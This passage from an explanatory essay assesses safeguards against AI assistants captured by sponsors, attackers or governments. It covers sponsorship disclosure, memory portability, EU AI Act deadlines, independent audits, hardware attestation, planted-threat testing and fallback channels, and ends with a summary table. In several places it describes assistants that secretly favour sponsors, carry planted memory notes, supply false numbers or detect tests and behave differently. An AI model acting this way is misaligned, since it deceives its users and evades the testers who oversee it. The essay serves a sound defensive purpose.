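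Requiring companies to disclose sponsorship costs less but protects users less, as the e-book experiment suggested. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when those estimates were higher. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Sponsorship labels at least let researchers count how often an assistant recommends its sponsors.

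### Taking data and memory elsewhere

Users can leave a disloyal assistant more easily if its replacement can quickly get the information the old one had about them. Since 2018, EU law has given people the right to receive the data they provided to a service in a machine-readable form. Regulators interpret this to include records of what a person did, but not the conclusions a company drew from them. Users should therefore be able to take their conversations with them, but perhaps not the profile that made the old assistant convenient.

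Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore applying portability rules to AI agents from the outset. Branwen's design would also make it easier to switch agents, because it keeps a running log of text that the user can train a new model on at any time. Similar rights have helped customers in simpler markets. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then accepted lower margins.

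A user who switches assistants because a company planted a note in the old one's memory may carry that note to the new one. Exported memory should therefore list each saved note in plain words, with its date and source, so that the user can remove any that arrived through a link.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, which the Act calls automation bias.

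This article does not yet apply. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the main duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

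Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the intermediaries people use at home. Asking a chatbot about a suspicious text is not one of the listed uses, and the Act's duties for users of AI systems do not apply to private individuals acting for themselves. Being aware of a bias also does not remove it, and the article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's errors.

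Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban could therefore apply to an assistant that pushed users into ruinous loans, but probably not to one that slightly favoured an airline. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI, though this rule does not require them to say who paid for its advice.

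### Audits and proof of which model is running

Someone has to detect breaches for any of these rules to be enforced, and auditors have little reason to look hard if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

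Auditors of AI companies could work under the same arrangement. They would also need access to hidden instructions and training records. Companies will resist this, partly because those records are valuable to competitors.

Users also need to know that the model answering them is the one the auditor examined. In the checker study described earlier, requests for one model sometimes went to an older one. *Attestation* can expose such swaps by applying the earlier fingerprint check to a running server. A chip in the server signs the loaded software's fingerprint with its built-in key, and the user's device connects only if the fingerprint matches a published version. Apple has used a system like this for some of its cloud AI since 2024. If the fingerprint covers the system prompt as well as the model, the owner can't secretly add a sentence to everyone's prompt.

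Attestation still can't detect a poisoned model, and it relies on the hardware keeping its keys secret. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted such keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The company that runs the servers has physical access, and a government may be able to demand it.

A supporter of guardian angels answered critics' worries about hackers by pointing to attested servers and a choice of several providers. Branwen's design also relies on attested servers. But if a model trains continually, its fingerprint keeps changing. The user could verify the original model and the training software, but would need the log to trace what the model had learned since.

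### Planted threats

Airports measure how often screeners miss threats by planting some themselves. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then reveals the test after the screener decides whether to stop the bag. Undercover testers also try to carry physical objects through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that US government testers had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

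An independent tester could send imitation scams to volunteers who rely on an AI intermediary, without telling them or the provider when. If the intermediary caught 75 of 100 imitation scams, its users would learn that its true detection rate was probably between 66% and 83%, however good it had seemed. The tester should also send honest messages, so that a provider can't score well by flagging everything.

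Testers can look for capture using pairs of cases that are identical except for who benefits. Suppose an assistant treats the two cases differently in 20 pairs, and favours the same bank in 17 of them. If these were honest errors, equally likely to favour either side, a result at least that favourable to the bank would occur only about once in 800 such trials.

Tests also have to include situations in which a captured intermediary would betray its user. If one test scenario in 500 is such a situation, testers need about 1,500 scenarios for a 95% chance of including at least one. At $20 each, these would cost $30,000, which a regulator could easily afford but most users could not.

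A capable model may detect that it is being tested. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, which went unnoticed until researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Convincing tests need realistic accounts, sums of money and histories, which take time to build. Tests also work only for threats that testers can recognise, which excludes the moral arguments that worried Dai.

Planted threats can also keep human overseers alert. In a laboratory search task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses. But people who expect tests may dismiss a real threat as another test.

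### Managing without the intermediary

Some kinds of practice do little to keep people capable of protecting themselves. In a 2025 study of about 19,500 employees at a California health system, training based on simulated phishing emails lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points.

Pilots may offer a better model. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control had held up fairly well, but many had trouble tracking their position without the computer's map or recognising a failed instrument. Those who kept following the flight in their heads while the automation flew did better. A scam filter could occasionally ask the user to judge a message before it shows its verdict. This would take a few seconds and record the independent judgement researchers need to measure appropriate reliance. No one has yet shown that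 this practice preserves people's ability to spot scams.

For large decisions, a separate channel should protect people better than practice does. British bank customers can dial 159 to reach their bank without relying on a number that a caller gave them. Google reported in 2019 that sending a code to the account owner's phone stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks, but only 76% of targeted ones. The separate channel has to avoid the intermediary, because a captured assistant could supply a false number or tell the user there was no need to call.

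Limiting what the intermediary can do alone also reduces the reward for capturing it. If a user confirms every transfer over $1,000 through another channel, a 1% commission on an unconfirmed transfer is at most $10, compared with $300 in the earlier pension example. A captor could still profit from many small transfers, so the limit should also apply to each month's total. Confirmation delays transfers, and users may be tempted to raise the limit after a few years without problems.

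The separate channel often needs a person at the other end. The bank in the earlier example has staff for only 50 calls a day. It could prepare for an AI failure without rehiring everybody if it could sort calls without the AI, perhaps by asking whether money had left the account that day. If 100 callers had urgent cases, staff for 100 calls could help them immediately while the others waited. The bank would have to pay for capacity it rarely needed, and switch the AI off now and then so that its staff kept practising on ordinary calls.

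All these fallbacks depend on someone deciding to use them. A customer about to send $20,000 can follow a rule about calling the bank, but a person whose political views an assistant has shifted over several years never faces a single decision that would prompt them to use a fallback.

### Safeguards against each route of capture

The ratings below are for decisions whose outcomes can be checked, such as payments, and assume that someone runs each safeguard competently. Most ratings would be lower for slow changes in people's opinions.

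| Safeguard | Messages, memory and sources | Poisoned training | Owners and advertisers | Governments | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run or personal model | Unproven | None | Good | Some | Upkeep, high cost and a less capable model |
| Agent advocates | Little | Little | Some | Little | Public funding; the advocate's owner may change course |
| Deposits and liability | Good for bulk messages, little for targeted ones | None | None | None | Shuts out honest strangers if deposits are high |
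| Duty of loyalty | None | Little | Some | None | Hard to prove a breach |
| Disclosure of sponsorship | None | None | Little | None | Users rarely discount advice enough |
| Portable data and memory | Little | Little | Some | Little | Can carry planted notes to the next assistant |
| Independent audits | Little | Some | Some | Little | Needs access to company secrets |
| Attestation | None | Only if someone swaps the model | Some | Some | Needs hardware that resists physical attack |
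| Planted threats | Good | Some | Some | Some | Needs many realistic cases that the model can't recognise |
| Separate channel for large decisions | Good | Good | Good | Some | Delay, and no protection below the limit |
| Practice and human experts | Some | Some | Some | Some | Users' time and idle staff |
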